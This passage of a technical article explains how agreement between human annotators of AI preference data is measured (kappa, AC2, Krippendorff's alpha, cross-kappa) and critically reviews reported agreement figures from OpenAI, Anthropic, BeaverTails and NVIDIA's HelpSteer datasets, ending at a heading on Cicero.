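AC2 is the weighted form of AC1. Gwet gives each pair of options $k$ and $l$ a weight $w_{kl}$ between 0 and 1, which for quadratic weighting is one minus the squared distance divided by the largest possible squared distance, here 36. The weighted agreement $A_w$ is the average weight that the annotators' pairs of labels earn, and

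$$AC_2 = \frac{A_w - E}{1 - E}, \qquad E = \frac{T_w}{q(q-1)}\sum_k \pi_k(1 - \pi_k)$$

where $q$ is the number of options, $T_w$ the sum of all the weights and $\pi_k$ the share of labels on option $k$. In the example $A_w$ is 0.961 and $E$ is 0.729, which gives an AC2 of 0.86.

| What counts as agreement | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same point | Percentage agreement | 20% |
| Exactly the same point | Cohen's kappa | 0.02 |
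| The same response preferred | Percentage agreement | 80% |
| The same response preferred | Cohen's kappa | 0.60 |
| Closeness on the scale | Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.82 |
| Closeness on the scale | Gwet's AC2 | 0.86 |

All six results describe the same twenty labels. Weighted kappa and AC2 suit projects that train on the strength of preferences, but they can mislead when training uses only the direction, as it commonly does. In comparison 4, the annotators chose −1 and 1, a squared distance of 4. The squared distance between 1 and 3 is also 4, but annotators who chose those points would both prefer B and give the reward model the same training pair. Software that numbers the six points from 1 to 6 treats −1 and 1 as neighbours, so it penalises a reversal of a slight preference even less. For a reward model trained on direction, the share of comparisons in which both annotators prefer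 the same response is more relevant.

Measured agreement also depends on how ties are counted. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students on a graduate computer science course label 720 comparisons from Anthropic's data, with two students labelling each one. The students had an hour of training and deliberately general instructions. They could choose A, B or no preference, and they gave the same answer 59% of the time. Under a softer rule, which also counts a match whenever either student had no preference, agreement was 81%. But the softer rule is easier to satisfy by chance. The students chose A 43% of the time, B 37% and neither 20%, so random labels with these frequencies would agree 36% of the time under the strict rule and 68% under the soft one. Corrected for chance, agreement is about 0.36 under the strict rule and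 0.40 under the soft one, so the 22-point increase in raw agreement is very little evidence that the students agreed more.

### Many annotators who share few comparisons

Cohen's kappa was made for two people who label the same items. Large projects have hundreds of annotators, and any two of them may never see the same comparison. Krippendorff's alpha can handle this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it for any number of annotators, any scale and incomplete data:

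$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is again the observed disagreement. $D_e$ is the disagreement expected between two labels drawn at random from the whole pool, whoever gave them. For a small example, take four annotators and five comparisons:

| Comparison | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | – |
| 2 | – | A | – | B |
| 3 | B | – | – | B |
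| 4 | – | – | A | – |
| 5 | B | B | – | A |

Comparison 4 has only one label, so the calculation excludes it, leaving ten labels. The annotators agree on comparisons 1 and 3. The only pair of labels on comparison 2 differs, as do two of the three pairs on comparison 5. The average disagreement rate, weighted by the number of labels on each comparison, is $D_o = (2 \times 1 + 3 \times \tfrac{2}{3})/10 = 0.4$. The ten labels are five As and five Bs, so two drawn at random differ with probability 5/9. Alpha is therefore $1 - 0.4/0.556 = 0.28$.

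On an ordered scale, alpha uses squared distances, as weighted kappa does. It is 0.83 for the ten comparisons on the six-point scale. Alpha also depends on the choice of distance. In Krippendorff's example with four annotators and twelve items, it is 0.743 if the five categories are treated as names, 0.815 if as ranks and 0.849 if as numbers with equal steps.

Researchers disagree about which measure to use when annotators label only partly overlapping sets of items. Wang and colleagues chose quadratic-weighted kappa over alpha for HelpSteer2 because few of its roughly 1,000 annotators shared a set of responses. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports alpha because its annotators shared only some items. The argument for alpha is stronger, since it pools all the labels and does not need two people with a common set. In a large dataset, the two measures probably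 differ little, because which annotator counts as "first" is arbitrary and the first and second columns of labels therefore have nearly the same distribution.

A group's average label is also more reliable than any one member's. For grades on a scale from 0 to 4, *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports an alpha of 0.571 for a single annotator and a reliability of 0.802 for a panel's average. A project that trains on one label per comparison needs the single-annotator figure, even if its paper emphasizes the panel figure.

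### Self-agreement

Two annotators may disagree because one was careless or because they hold stable but different views. Self-agreement helps tell these cases apart. An annotator who reverses half of their choices a few days later was probably close to guessing, while one who repeats nearly all of them has a stable standard, whether or not others share it. Researchers rarely measure self-agreement. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main computational linguistics archive reported it.

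*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how consistently annotators repeat their own preference labels. Participants recruited through the platform Prolific compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, where only one response used personal information about them. They answered on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier answers. Across 75 comparisons, they preferred the same response 68.0% of the time.

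| First answer | Same response preferred after three days | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These participants were judging answers to their own questions, so no researcher could have corrected them. The result shows that preferences can be unstable even when the annotator is the person best placed to judge. The sample is small, however. If the 75 choices were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 57% to 79%, and it should be wider because the choices came from only ten people. The 68.0% is also not directly comparable with agreement on a forced choice, because someone who first preferred A and later found the responses about the same would count as inconsistent without having switched to B.

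Slight preferences were less stable than strong ones, so the researchers tested their reward models only on strong ones. This makes the test less noisy but leaves out comparisons where the preference was slight.

People can be much more consistent on other questions. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* rated pairs of responses on form, on meaning and overall, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reverse order. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. Different annotators agreed less on meaning (rank correlation 0.445) than on form (0.688). Because individuals were consistent, their disagreement about meaning is more likely to come from different standards than from carelessness.

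People's answers also depend on the question format. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study both rated responses individually and compared them in pairs. Under the strict rule, their ratings and comparisons implied the same preference only 60% of the time.

Repeating comparisons takes time and money, and the result may partly reflect fatigue or distraction (*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*). If the delay is short, people may remember their earlier choice, which raises measured agreement. Waiting three days and changing the order of the responses reduce that risk.

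### How filtering raises the figure

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a published agreement figure can depend on what the project removed first. Scale AI had three to five annotators compare each pair of responses on a six-point scale, which NVIDIA used again for its third dataset. The scale had no tie option, so that annotators would look closely at small differences. Quadratic-weighted kappa for the raw labels was 0.489.

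As with HelpSteer2, NVIDIA then kept the three labels closest to one another and dropped any comparison where those three spanned more than two points. For example, it would drop a comparison labelled −3, −1, 2 and 3, because the closest three labels (−1, 2 and 3) span four points. This step removed about 10% of the comparisons, and kappa rose to 0.843. NVIDIA next averaged the three labels, rounded the result, and dropped comparisons that came out at 0. Labels of −1, −1 and 1, for example, average −0.33, which rounds to 0. This removed 22% of the remaining comparisons, and kappa rose to 0.878. It left 7,118 comparisons, about 70% of the original number.

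Keeping only the labels that agree most raises measured agreement whether or not those labels are right, though some of the removed labels were surely mistakes. If five people labelled a two-way choice by tossing coins, at least three of them would always match, so a project that kept the closest three labels would find perfect agreement on every comparison. Six options and fewer annotators weaken the effect but do not remove it. This selection can also hide strong dissent. If four people give −3, 2, 2 and 3, the project keeps 2, 2 and 3 and records that B is clearly better, even though one of the four thought A was much better.

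The 0.489 indicates how well two annotators from this workforce would agree on the next comparison they see, while the 0.878 describes the consistency of the labels that NVIDIA released after filtering. The 0.890 that Wang and colleagues published for the 2025 dataset was also calculated after such filtering. Neither of the higher figures is evidence of how well the annotators were trained.

Agreement can also jump when whole comparisons are removed rather than individual labels. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the comparisons on which their two students were three or four points apart on a five-point scale, about 13% of the total, weighted kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.72. If those comparisons were inherently ambiguous, the students should also have disagreed when they rated the responses separately, but disagreement in the two formats had a correlation of only about 0.2. Much of the disagreement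 the filter removed was therefore specific to those labels on that occasion, and another pair of students might have disagreed about a different 13%.

### Cross-replication reliability

An agreement figure needs a benchmark. A widely used scale from 1977 calls a kappa above 0.6 "substantial", and many journals expect at least that. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, argue that a fixed threshold makes no sense for subjective tasks with varied crowd workers. Kappa for judgements of user preference, for instance, is typically between 0.3 and 0.5. They propose having another group label the same items and using its results as the benchmark.

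Their measure of agreement between the groups, cross-kappa, works like kappa, except that every pair of labels contains one from each group:

$$\kappa_x(X,Y) = 1 - \frac{d_o(X,Y)}{d_e(X,Y)}$$

Here $d_o$ is the average disagreement between a label from group $X$ and one from group $Y$ on the same item, and $d_e$ is the average over all pairings of items. A low cross-kappa can have two causes. The groups may have different standards, or they may share a standard but apply it so inconsistently that no two people agree much, even within one group. To separate these, Wong and colleagues divide by the agreement within each group:

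$$\text{normalised } \kappa_x = \frac{\kappa_x(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\kappa_X}\,\sqrt{\kappa_Y}}$$

A result near 1 means that the groups differ from each other no more than their own members do.

One study compared raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur using four million judgements of facial expressions in videos. The raters saw the same videos on the same platform, so differences between the cities came from the raters.

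| Emotion and cities | Within the first city | Within the second city | Between cities | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 | 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

People in different cities agreed about sadness almost as much as people in the same city did. Hardly anyone agreed about awe, even within a city, so the low agreement between cities is little evidence of cultural difference. Labels for contentment were fairly consistent within each city but had nothing in common between the two. Measuring agreement only within each city would have made both sets of contentment labels look sound.

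Suppose trained annotators agree with one another on 80% of two-way choices and untrained ones on 65%, which gives kappas of 0.60 and 0.30. If a trained and an untrained annotator agree 70% of the time, cross-kappa is 0.40 and normalised cross-kappa is 0.94. The untrained annotators then have much the same preferences as the trained ones but label less consistently, and collecting several labels per comparison could make up for most of the difference. If the two agree only 57% of the time, cross-kappa is 0.14 and the normalised value is 0.33. The groups then want different things from a response, and more labels from untrained annotators would only measure their different preferences more precisely.

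This approach compares groups without assuming that either is correct, as does *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026). Across text-annotation tasks from 14 papers, crowd workers' alpha with the human coders averaged 0.199, compared with 0.329 for language models. Counting how often workers match the researchers, by contrast, treats the researchers' labels as perfect. Wong and colleagues note that if those labels are inconsistent, even an ideal worker cannot score 100%.

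One proposed method has trusted annotators relabel a random sample of a project's crowd data, with at least two of them labelling each item so that agreement within the trusted group can be measured. Crowd workers who agree with one another far more than the trusted annotators do may be colluding or following guidelines that oversimplify the task. The method still needs further testing on data where nearly all labels fall into one category.

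### A fair comparison of trained and untrained groups

To separate the effect of training from that of selection, a project should recruit people from one pool and assign them to training at random. The two effects were mixed in OpenAI's 2020 project. The trained and untrained groups then label the same comparisons, drawn at random from the prompts and responses that the reward model will learn from. None of these comparisons should have appeared in the practice round, or the trained group may remember the answers.

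*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how to match two conditions, although it compares labelling methods instead of groups of annotators. The same 15 experts judged the same 150 Chinese paintings by rating each one and by comparing pairs. Agreement on the order of the paintings was higher for comparisons (0.795) than for ratings (0.697), on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. The experts had made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, which might have explained the gap, so the researchers repeated the analysis with equal numbers of judgements and of annotators. Agreement was still higher for comparisons. A comparison of trained and untrained groups needs the same check, because averaging labels can make a group with more annotators or more judgements look more consistent.

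Each annotator should see the two responses in an independently chosen random order. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether annotators favoured the response they read last or whether stronger models had more often supplied the second response. A shared habit of choosing the second response counts as agreement if everyone sees the same order, but correctly lowers measured agreement if the order varies between annotators.

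Each comparison needs at least two labels from each group, and preferably three or more, to calculate agreement within and between the groups. Asking annotators to relabel some comparisons after several days shows how consistent each annotator is. Having researchers label a subset measures how often annotators agree with them, but if the researchers also ran the training, a rise in this agreement shows only that the trained group learned the researchers' preferences. If the scale includes a tie, pairs of identical responses, such as those in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, can reveal annotators who are not reading the responses.

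Trained and untrained annotators must have the same options. If only the trained annotators may declare a tie, they can avoid the hardest choices, and their agreement on the rest will rise. The same rule for counting ties must also apply to both groups, and researchers should choose it before seeing any results.

Uncertainty in measured agreement comes from the choice of annotators as well as the choice of comparisons. Gwet analyses data in which five people classified 40 newspaper articles, with an alpha of 0.48. The 95% interval is 0.34 to 0.61 if it allows only for a different choice of articles, and 0.24 to 0.72 if it also allows for different annotators. Questions about training in general require the wider kind of interval, because the next project will train different people. One way to calculate it is the bootstrap, which resamples the comparisons and the annotators in each group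 with replacement, recalculates the difference in agreement between the groups, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval. With only five annotators per group, it will usually be too wide to show whether the groups differ, however many comparisons they label.

A project should first publish agreement figures for all the labels, before removing any annotators, labels or comparisons. If it then filters the data, it should apply the same rule to both groups and report how much of each group's data it removed. A rule that drops 10% of the trained group's comparisons and 40% of the untrained group's might leave two datasets with the same kappa, and the difference between 10% and 40% would then be the main result.

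## Agreement rates reported by data-collection projects

Published agreement figures rarely come from a fair comparison of trained and untrained annotators. OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA measured agreement to check their own data, using comparisons and scales of their own choosing, and none of them randomly assigned workers to training. The table below lists their figures alongside those from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a safety dataset from Peking University. For *BeaverTails*, about 70 workers labelled answers to provocative questions as safe or unsafe, then ranked the answers to each question separately by helpfulness and harmlessness.

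Where a project published only raw agreement, the last column is based on an assumed chance agreement of 25% for four options and 50% for two. For the BeaverTails safety labels, chance agreement is instead calculated from the published shares of safe and unsafe answers, about 45% and 55%.

| Project and year | Who agreed with whom | Options | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
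| OpenAI 2019, most positive continuation of a text | Two labellers | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Author and labeller | 4 | 44% | 0.25 |
| | Two authors | 4 | 62% | 0.49 |
| OpenAI 2019, Reddit summaries | Two labellers | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| | Author and labeller | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Two authors | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| OpenAI 2020, Reddit summaries from one model | Labeller and researcher | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
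| | Two researchers | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| OpenAI 2020, all training comparisons | Labeller and researcher | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| | Two labellers | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| OpenAI 2022, InstructGPT | Two screened labellers | 2, from rankings with ties | 72.6% | About 0.45 |
| | Two unscreened labellers | 2, from rankings with ties | 77.3% | About 0.55 |
| Anthropic 2022, conversations | Worker and researcher | 2 | About 63% | 0.26 |
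| BeaverTails 2023, helpfulness | Two workers | 2 | 62.4% | 0.25 |
| BeaverTails 2023, harmlessness | Two workers | 2 | 60.9% | 0.22 |
| BeaverTails 2023, safe or unsafe | Two workers | 2 | 81.7% | 0.63 |
| BeaverTails 2023, quality checks | Worker and researcher | Mixed | 60–70%, later 88–92% | Not computable |
| HelpSteer 2023, ranking of model outputs | Three volunteers | 3 responses to rank | Not published | 0.38 |
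| HelpSteer2 2024, helpfulness ratings | Two annotators | 5 | Not published | 0.47 at first, 0.79 at the end |
| HelpSteer2-Preference 2024 | Two annotators | 6 | Not published | 0.49 before filtering, 0.88 after |
| HelpSteer3-Preference 2025 | Two annotators | 6 | Not published | 0.89 after filtering |

The last three rows are weighted kappas, so they can't be ranked against the rows above. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) give 38% and 46% as the agreement rates between authors and labellers in the body of their paper, but as the rates between labellers in their appendix. The table follows the appendix, which lists all three kinds of pair separately.

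### How much depends on the comparisons

In 2020, OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest summary comparisons and about 80% of the easiest. In the hardest, the same trained policy generated both summaries, with a sampling setting that makes output more random. In the easiest, a model trained only to imitate generated one summary and the post's author wrote the other. The researchers had the same criteria and experience in both cases, but chance-corrected agreement was 0.30 for the hardest and 0.60 for the easiest. Two projects could therefore report agreement rates 15 points apart solely because they chose different responses to compare.

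Stiennon and colleagues report agreement rates for the hired labellers ranging from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. The range therefore reflects both skill and difficulty. The researchers' agreement rate varied by 15 points with difficulty alone, which suggests that difficulty accounts for a good part of the labellers' 20-point range.

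The researchers agreed about 95% of the time after discussing the comparisons with each other. Discussion settled much of their disagreement, so that part did not come from fixed differences in taste. This is encouraging for training, since feedback on a labelled comparison is a similar kind of discussion. But people who have just discussed a comparison are no longer judging it independently, so the 95% does not measure how often they would agree on the next one without talking.

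Anthropic's agreement rate was 63%, which it called poor, while OpenAI's was 77%. Differences in training and vetting may explain the gap, but the two projects differed in nearly everything else as well. Anthropic's workers judged open conversations, while OpenAI's judged short summaries against a list of criteria. Many of Anthropic's replies were the best of sixteen attempts by a large model, as scored by a preference model, which probably made the two replies in each pair more alike. Anthropic's 63% is also only slightly below the rate that OpenAI's researchers reached on their hardest comparisons. If Anthropic's pairs were that hard, its workers were close to the level of researchers.

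The 63% agreement between workers and researchers also comes from a small sample of about 320 comparisons. Anthropic suspected the sample was unrepresentative because its preference models did several points worse on it than on the full test set. The largest of these models, trained on the workers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. If the workers had been applying a different standard, a model trained on their labels should have agreed with the researchers less often than they did. The result fits better with workers who shared roughly the researchers' standard but made many individual errors, some of which cancelled out in training.

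Projects also counted agreement differently. In 2020, OpenAI excluded every comparison on which either person was indifferent, which removes many close calls and raises the rate. Anthropic kept only comparisons on which the worker had expressed more than the weakest preference, which should also have raised its rate. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues required annotators to choose among four continuations or summaries, however similar they were.

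### OpenAI's labellers in 2019 and 2020

Of the projects in the table, the two summarisation projects come closest to a before-and-after comparison. Both used Reddit posts and measured agreement on outputs from a single model. Chance-corrected agreement between labellers and researchers rose from 0.17 to 0.54, equivalent to a rise from about 59% to 77% agreement on a two-way choice.

Easier comparisons probably didn't cause this rise. If the summaries had become easier to tell apart, the researchers should also have agreed with one another more often, but their chance-corrected agreement was 0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020. The change was probably in the labellers or in what the researchers told them. This comparison is rough, because kappa for picking the best of four summaries isn't directly comparable to kappa for picking the better of two, and the 2020 figure for researchers has a margin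 of four points either way.

Several possible causes of the rise remain, and they coincided. OpenAI gave the new labellers practice with feedback, but it also dismissed those who did badly, paid by the hour and wrote new criteria. The 2019 labellers had also worked under time pressure. Ziegler and colleagues expected to need fresh labels while the policy was training, so Scale AI changed its usual quality systems to deliver them very quickly. Any of these differences could have moved the rate by several points, and the published figures are not enough to separate their effects.

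In the 2020 project, labellers matched researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers matched each other 73% of the time (±4 points). The gap could easily be chance, so it is not good evidence that labellers outperformed researchers. Over the whole training set, labellers matched researchers 73% of the time. The figures support the claim that people hired for the job can reach the researchers' level on a narrow task. The 2019 project had left open whether anyone but the researchers could do it.

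The 2019 figures cover two tasks that went to the same firm under the same quality system. When labellers picked the most positive continuation of a text, they matched the authors (44%) more often than they matched one another (38%). On summaries, they matched one another 46% of the time and the authors only 38%. Normalised cross-kappa, which allows for inconsistency within each group, is about 0.87 for positive continuations and 0.47 for summaries. Labellers seem to have shared the authors' aim on the first task but applied it inconsistently. On summaries, they seem to have shared a habit that the authors did not, which fits their liking for copied sentences.

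Ziegler and colleagues had only 100 queries per task, each labelled by two authors. The rate between authors and labellers has a margin of five points. Shifting it by that much gives a range of 0.64 to 1.09 for the first value and 0.29 to 0.65 for the second, so the contrast is suggestive at best. If it is real, better instructions would have helped most on the summaries, where extra labels from the same people would mainly have repeated the habit.

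### Screened and unscreened labellers for InstructGPT

In OpenAI's InstructGPT project, labellers who had passed a screening test agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, while those who had not taken it agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, the reverse of the expected order. The published margins are too small to explain the gap.

Screening may not improve consistency and may even reduce it. OpenAI chose the screened team partly for its variety, and a varied team may well disagree more about sensitive prompts.

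The groups also did different work, since the unscreened labellers only compared the outputs of finished models. Training comparisons mostly involved several responses from the same kind of supervised model, which are hard to separate, whereas in evaluations one model can be plainly better. OpenAI's labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. Two people who each prefer the new model 85% of the time, independently of each other, will agree $0.85^2 + 0.15^2$, or about 75%, of the time. If the 77.3% came largely from evaluations like that one and the 72.6% from training comparisons, the unscreened group could have been the less consistent of the two after correcting for chance. When GPT-3 had a well-made prompt with examples, labellers preferred the new model 71% of the time, which lowers the chance rate to about 59%.

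The instructions for the final evaluations also had different priorities from those for the training data. A clear rule that truth outweighs helpfulness can decide a comparison that would otherwise depend on taste. OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses and could rank two equally, so chance agreement also depends on how often each group gave ties and how OpenAI counted them.

These results do not measure the effect of training, because the two groups differed in whether they took a screening test, and the group that skipped it was not necessarily untrained. They show that a group can agree on about three comparisons in four without passing a demanding screen. They do not show whether the screened labellers were better at noticing harmful text.

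### Two months of quality checks at BeaverTails

BeaverTails shows the largest improvement in the table. Peking University hired the labelling firm AIJet Data, whose own inspectors reviewed each batch before the researchers checked at least 10% of it. The contract required 90% agreement for a batch to pass, and the researchers rejected every batch in the first two weeks. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

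The firm had screened about 200 applicants and kept 70 who matched the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test. These workers then matched the researchers on fewer than 70% of real items. The test was a poor guide to agreement on the job, probably because its cases were clearer than the real ones or because it did not cover the questions that later caused trouble.

The problem was mostly with definitions. At first, each worker judged in one pass whether an answer was safe and how it ranked. Researchers and workers disagreed about the extent to which a wrong answer counts as harmful, and about how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control or legalising marijuana. Ji and colleagues concluded that their criteria had been too simple and split the job into two stages. In the first, workers marked yes or no for each of 14 kinds of harm, and an answer counted as safe only if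 it involved none of them. In the second, workers ranked answers that already had a safety label.

This change alone came with a rise of roughly 15% in agreement, which is more than half of the total climb of about 25 points if it means percentage points, but closer to 10 points if it means 15% of the starting rate. The rest came while AIJet collected the workers' questions and discussed them with the researchers almost every day, which is a form of training. Workers were also gaining practice, and AIJet's inspectors were learning what the researchers would reject. Ji and colleagues describe a stable team of 70 full-time workers, so dismissals probably explain less here than in OpenAI's projects.

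The new design would also raise agreement on some pairs even if workers understood harm no better than before. The guidelines required workers to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one for harmlessness. Once the safety labels were fixed in advance, that rule decided the order of any pair with one safe and one unsafe answer, without any judgement from the workers.

A more serious problem is that the 90% agreement in the final quality checks cannot be a rate of independent agreement on preferences, because workers agreed with each other too rarely. If every worker had matched the researchers on 90% of two-way choices, any two workers would have agreed on at least 80%. They agreed on only 62.4% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.9% of harmlessness comparisons. The 90% may largely reflect the safety labels, on which two workers agreed 81.7% of the time. It may also reflect the checking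 method, since the researchers were inspecting labels that others had already given and reviewed. Someone asked whether a label is acceptable will often accept either answer on a close call, whereas two people choosing separately will often choose differently.

The same university group later tested the effect of criteria more directly. For its work on a training method called Safe RLHF, it had workers rank responses separately for helpfulness and safety, then had a set of responses labelled with one overall preference instead. The same people wrote the guidelines, and the firm otherwise followed the same procedures. Two workers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% on the overall preference. The share of labels that the researchers approved fell from at least 90% to below 80%. Some of the drop in agreement could be due to habit, because the workers had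 more practice with the separate questions. Even so, the results support the view that the question put to workers accounted for much of the earlier rise.

### The HelpSteer series, 2023 to 2025

NVIDIA's annotators for the first HelpSteer dataset took a course and a test, but only one person rated each response, so no agreement rate exists for the training data. The 0.38 in the table is Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters, and it comes from a separate evaluation. For that evaluation, Wang and colleagues had twelve volunteers rank the outputs of three models, with three volunteers for each prompt. The volunteers had at least an undergraduate education in computing or a related field. Because the figure describes volunteers doing a different task, it is not a baseline for the trained annotators.

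For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues published agreement for the initial collection, after improvements to the process, and after a final filter. The improvements were clearer guidelines and the removal of distrusted annotators and outlying ratings. The final filter dropped a prompt if annotators' helpfulness ratings for either response differed by more than two points. Because annotators rated five qualities, the figures give some hint of what each step did.

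| Quality rated | Correlation with helpfulness | Initial kappa | After improvements | After final filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.94 | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.18 | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.06 | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |

The final filter raised kappa by about 0.08 for helpfulness and correctness, 0.04 for coherence, and 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. The gain was smaller for qualities less closely linked to helpfulness, as expected from a filter that selects on helpfulness and does not train annotators. The earlier step raised agreement on verbosity by 0.19, although verbosity has almost no connection with helpfulness. Discarding ratings that disagreed about helpfulness could hardly have produced that gain by itself. Clearer guidelines could have,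 and so could removing careless annotators, who would be erratic on every quality.

NVIDIA and Scale AI excluded about half of the ratings. Responses received 3.41 ratings on average, so keeping the closest three can have removed only about 12% of them, and the final filter removed about another 10%. Most of the discarded ratings must therefore have been excluded in other ways, such as through Scale AI's reviews and its removal of whole annotators. Because so many ratings were discarded, the rise in agreement from 0.47 to 0.71 is weak evidence that the remaining annotators improved.

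Wang and colleagues reported a kappa for each pool of annotators, generalist and specialist, in the 2025 dataset: 0.896 for general prompts, 0.894 for science and mathematics, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for other languages. The first three are nearly identical, but they are weak evidence on whether a degree or a programming job affected agreement, because each pool judged different prompts and all four figures describe the data after filtering, which could have hidden an earlier difference.

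The lower weighted kappa for other languages does not show that the translation firm's annotators were less careful, because weighted kappa also depends on the spread of the labels. The multilingual preferences were milder, with a standard deviation of 1.70 points, against 2.04 for the general ones. Working backwards from the two kappas gives an average squared distance between two annotators of about 0.83 in the multilingual pool and 0.87 in the general pool. By this rough calculation, annotators disagreed by about the same amount in both pools, and kappa was lower in the multilingual pool because its labels were less spread out.

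Projects could learn more from their existing records without running an experiment. OpenAI's shared pool in 2020 held comparisons that several people had labelled, and the same workers labelled AIJet's batches week after week. From such records, a project could publish agreement for only the workers who stayed from start to finish, on one kind of comparison and under one set of instructions. Dismissals, changing responses and changing criteria could then not explain a rise in agreement. Practice still could, because workers who label for two months may improve without feedback. Only a group that did the same work without feedback could show how much of the rise came from training.

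## Experiments comparing trained and untrained annotators

In every project described so far, the workers, the comparisons or the instructions changed along with the training. Some researchers have come closer to an experiment by giving two groups the same material, or by testing the same people before and after training. Few of these studies asked for preferences between chatbot responses. Most had people score summaries, categorise a chatbot's behaviour in counselling conversations or answer questions with a right answer, so their results apply to preference labels only by analogy.

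### Screening 200 workers to judge summaries

Early studies of crowd workers had mixed results. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, cite 2009 work in which untrained MTurk workers could match experts, and 2010 work in which their judgements of summaries were poor. Zhang and colleagues then built a procedure for selecting workers and measured how much it helped.

The researchers admitted only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. They gave 200 of these workers, in four rounds of 50, a qualification task that consisted of training followed by a test. Workers first read definitions of six qualities of a summary, such as whether everything in it can be found in the article, with good and bad examples of each. They also had to restate the instructions in their own words. In the test, they answered yes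 or no for each quality of three summaries, and the researchers compared the answers with their own. The last document included a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers, which catches people who click without reading.

Sixty-two workers failed this attention check, and another 112 made more than one mistake on the test. Eight made no mistakes and 18 made one. These 26 could go on to an endurance task of about an hour, rating 40 summaries on a ten-point scale. The researchers passed everyone who finished it, twelve people in all, including one who often submitted ratings in less time than it takes to read the article.

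In the final task, which was new to everybody, workers read a reference summary and four other summaries of the same text. They scored on a five-point scale how much of each summary's information appeared in the reference, and vice versa. Eight of the twelve selected workers completed all 30 sets of summaries. Zhang and colleagues gave the same sets to 276 MTurk workers who had the required platform record but had not taken part before, and to eight workers from CloudResearch, a service that helps researchers recruit reliable annotators.

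| Workers | Number | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the qualification and endurance tasks | 8 | 0.534 |
| Recruited through CloudResearch | 8 | 0.513 |
| Other MTurk workers | 276 | 0.080 |
| Other MTurk workers, each group of five replaced by its median | 4 groups per set | 0.188 |
| Other MTurk workers whom a statistical filter rated competent | About 53 | 0.380 |

An alpha of 0.080 is close to what random scoring would produce, even though all 276 workers had long histories and near-perfect approval rates. The platform's record was therefore a poor guide to reliability here. Taking medians helped only slightly. The statistical filter estimates each worker's competence from the answers and drops the lowest-rated workers. Its strictest setting raised alpha to 0.754 but left 12 of the 30 sets with no labels.

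The eight selected workers differed from the 276 in more than their test results. They had read a short course on judging summaries and practised for an hour, and they each rated 120 summaries in the final task, while the others rated about eight. Even so, selection probably explains most of the gap. The CloudResearch workers agreed almost as well without taking the course. All 200 candidates had taken it, yet their average alpha on the qualification test was only 0.25. Excluding the 62 who failed the attention check raised that figure to 0.41 with no further training.

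The selection was also cheap, at $514 in total, or about $43 for each worker found. But the qualification task paid one dollar, or two dollars an hour, so some of the 112 people who failed may have been capable workers with little reason to try.

The selected workers were consistent, but it is unclear whether they were right. Zhang and colleagues compared the workers' median scores with those of a group of experts on 50 questions. The rank correlation with the experts was 0.03 for the selected workers, 0.08 for the CloudResearch workers and 0.10 for the filtered workers. The interval for the selected workers runs from −0.61 to 0.65, so the result fits anything from strong disagreement with the experts to fairly good agreement. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts', with an interval from 0.41 to 0.96. No model could predict the experts that well if their judgements were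 mostly noise. The selected and CloudResearch workers also agreed significantly with each other, so they may have shared a standard that differed from the experts'.

The GPT-4 result is a problem for anyone repeating this procedure now, because a worker who pasted the test questions into a language model would probably pass and look consistent and expert.

### Gated instruction in Cicero

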